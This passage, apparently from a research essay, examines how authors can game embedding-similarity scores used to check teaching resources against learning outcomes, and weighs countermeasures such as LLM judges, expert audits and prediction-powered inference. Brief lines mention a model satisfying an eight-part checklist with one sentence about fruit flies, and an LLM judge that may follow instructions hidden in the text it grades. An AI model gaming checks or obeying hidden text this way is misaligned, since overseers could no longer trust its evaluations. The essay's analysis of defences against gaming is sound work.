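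This gives a school a reason to combine a similarity score with a different kind of check, such as whether the exercises require students to do what the outcomes describe. Restating the outcomes raises the similarity score, and adding easy exercises might raise the exercise score, but good teaching raises both. Combining checks doesn't help if the same trick works on both. For example, if the second check were an LLM judge that scored restated outcomes as highly as teaching, these checks would give publishers no reason to teach.

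Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how much each activity raises each score, which schools don't yet know for teaching resources. Even with that knowledge, a good rule can be hard to find. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the problem to people who don't fully know the rule or what their effort will achieve.

A school or platform could set its pass mark above the score that a resource can reach by restating the outcomes without better teaching. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that an organisation that anticipates people's responses purely in its own interest can also steer them towards improvement. But such a pass mark may not be possible with a similarity score alone, since a near copy of the outcome statement can score almost 1.

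### Hiding the reference text or using several

The easiest safeguard is probably to keep the comparison texts secret. A platform could publish the outcomes but compare resources with accepted lessons that it does not identify, so copying the wording of the outcomes would help less.

Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that a rule can stay secret, since people can infer it from its decisions, and they say that secrecy favours insiders over outsiders. Secrecy can also make the decisions less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error when people don't know the rule. They give a condition under which this price is above zero, in which case the organisation should publish the rule. A platform can allow for rewording more easily if it can predict what authors will do, and authors who are guessing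 at the rule are harder to predict.

Choosing at random among several accepted lessons would make it less useful to imitate any one of them. However, experts would first have to find and approve several good lessons per topic, and an author could still aim for wording that resembles all of them a little. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) recommend mixing public and private evaluation for organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. They support this with theory and simulations, so it is only a hint of what might work for publishers.

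### Asking for evidence of each outcome

Ranking resources by their lowest similarity score on any outcome would expose some that omit an outcome, but not those that only restate it. A reviewer or program would therefore need to identify the explanation, worked example or exercise that teaches each outcome. A sentence that only announces the outcome would not count.

A simple program could do some of this by deleting sentences that closely match an outcome statement and scoring the resource again. In the two-dimensional example with one restatement, the cosine would fall back from 0.65 to 0.50. A real lesson's score would drop little because its explanations would remain. The program would miss looser paraphrases, so it would make raising the score through restatement harder but not impossible.

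The evidence for checks of this kind is indirect. Replacing one similarity score with a bar for each section helped pupils write better summaries of difficult texts, and rewards based on questions about content worked better than BERTScore in the reconstruction study. But a model satisfied an eight-part checklist with a single sentence about fruit flies, so naming each required item can't be enough. The main drawback is the labour involved. A course with five outcomes needs five judgements per resource, and a reviewer may have to try solving an exercise to discover that it is unsuitable.

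### Adding a second kind of model

A language model that reads each resource against the outcomes could detect some errors that embeddings miss. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer demonstrated such errors with five correct statements, each worded differently, about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine. They made three wrong versions of each statement with small changes, such as replacing absolute temperatures with degrees Celsius. When they embedded all 20 statements, the correct ones lay closer to their own wrong versions than to each other. In the real exam solutions, the correlation between embedding similarity and similarity in marks was only 0.20, even for the best combination of model and transcription. They suggest that using a language model with a marking scheme may be a more direct approach.

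How much a second check adds depends on whether misaligned resources can also pass it through rewording. Suppose a resource has to pass both checks, and the second also passes 80% of aligned and 20% of misaligned resources. Suppose too that, within each group, its mistakes are unrelated to those of the similarity score.

| Situation | Aligned passes, score alone | Aligned passes, both checks |
|---|---|---|
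| No rewording | 80% | 94% |
| All misaligned resources reworded; only the score is fooled | 50% | 80% |
| All misaligned resources reworded; both checks are fooled | 50% | 50% |

The middle row is encouraging, but requiring two passes also cuts the share of aligned resources that get through from 80% to 64%. Real checks would probably fall between the last two rows. GPT-4o, for example, resisted queries pasted into nonsense much better than queries added to relevant passages. An LLM judge may also follow instructions hidden in the text.

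The extra computation should be manageable. Rating 500 resources against their outcomes takes 500 calls to a language model. Comparing every pair of resources would take 124,750 calls, and Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer consider embeddings attractive for that kind of task.

### Random expert audits

The most reliable way to check whether a pass still indicates alignment is to have experts review a random sample of current passes. If 62% of passes are aligned, an audit of 50 would estimate that share to within about 13 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank publishers, but it would usually be enough to show that the share had dropped from 80%.

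Audits can also deter rewording. Suppose a publisher earns G when a misaligned resource passes unnoticed and loses L when an audit catches it. If the platform audits a share p of passes and the experts always catch misaligned resources, rewording stops paying when

p ≥ G / (G + L)

If a publisher loses nine times as much when caught as it gains from an undeserved pass, the platform has to audit one pass in ten to deter gaming. The penalty should depend on what the resource fails to teach, not on how closely its wording matches the outcomes, because honest authors use that wording too. Experts also make mistakes, so publishers should be able to appeal.

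Kim and colleagues propose an algorithm for choosing whom to audit on a limited budget, which is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible result by their measure of detection. Targeting suspicious resources should catch more bad ones per review, but it would make the overall problem look worse than it is, so a platform also needs some random audits.

Audits should cover every subject, because a good overall figure can hide poor results in some of them. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, simulated 30 experiments with data from a video platform and checked whether early user activity led to the same decisions as a long-term measure. It did in 29 experiments, although the early measure pointed the wrong way in 68% of the comparisons within groups of users. Even the overall agreement is less impressive than it looks, because approving every change would also have been right in 29 cases.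 A similarity score that works for first aid but fails for statistics could likewise look good on average if most of the resources were about first aid.

### Correcting the score with a small expert sample

The same expert labels can correct estimates that a platform makes from the score. A method called prediction-powered inference combines a program's verdicts on all resources with expert verdicts on a random sample. If a pass or an expert's acceptance counts as 1 and a failure or rejection as 0, its simplest estimate of the share of aligned resources is

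share the score passes + average of (expert verdict − score's verdict) in the sample

In the last row of the pass-rate table, the score passes 80% of all submissions. If experts labeled 100 random submissions, they would accept about 50, while the score would pass about 80. The average difference, expert minus score, is −0.30, so the corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, which is right.

The score only adds precision, since experts could get the same answer from their 100 labels alone. The formula adjusts if the sample happens to contain too many high-scoring resources. A refined version gives the score less weight when it agrees less with the experts. With that version, if the score's verdict correlates at r with the expert's, n labels give about the same precision as n / (1 − r²) labels without the score.

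| Misaligned resources reworded | Correlation with experts | What 100 expert labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 156 labels |
| Half | 0.31 | 111 labels |
| All | 0 | 100 labels |

The estimate remains valid as the score deteriorates, but the savings in expert labeling disappear. Without the adjusted weight, the method can do worse than the expert labels alone. The labeled sample also has to come from current submissions, since old labels would reflect the old relationship between score and alignment. The method estimates how many resources are aligned, not which ones, so a platform can use it to monitor its score but not to decide whether to accept a particular textbook.

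### A test with rejected resources

Researchers could measure the effect of rewording directly, using the 22 topics for which Molavi Hajiagha and colleagues have both expert-labelled videos and written outcomes. The first step would be to make several versions of each rejected video's transcript.

| Version | Change to the rejected transcript |
|---|---|
| Control | Add sentences about the course that don't mention its outcomes |
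| Announced | Add the same amount of text, stating the outcomes at the beginning |
| Reworded | Use the outcomes' wording throughout, without adding any explanation, example or exercise |
| Repaired | Add the missing teaching, correct errors and remove unrelated material |

Experts would then review the versions without knowing which one they are reading. If they now accept an announced or reworded version, that should not count as a failure of the score. The researchers would score every version twice, against the outcome statement and against an accepted video, because authors can see the outcomes but usually not the video.

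The main result would be the overtaking rate, the share of correctly ordered pairs in which the rejected resource moves above the accepted one after the change. Suppose a topic has four accepted and five rejected videos, which form 20 pairs, and the score orders 16 of them correctly. If rewording the rejected videos reverses four of those 16 pairs, the overtaking rate is 25% and pairwise ranking accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The control version shows how much of this effect comes from adding text alone.

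A second round should reword the accepted videos too. If the original order returns, the harm comes mainly from some authors knowing about the score when others don't. If it doesn't return, the score has lost information that giving every author the same knowledge can't restore.

The repaired version matters as much as the reworded one. If the researchers recorded how long each change takes, they could estimate how much an hour of teaching (t) and an hour of rewording (w) change the score. They would also see whether the changes that experts value most raise the score most.

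If the drop in accuracy varied between topics with a standard deviation of 0.14, as Voyage's accuracy did, the standard error of the average drop across 22 topics would be about 0.03. The test would be large enough to detect a drop of ten percentage points, but a drop of three could easily be due to chance.
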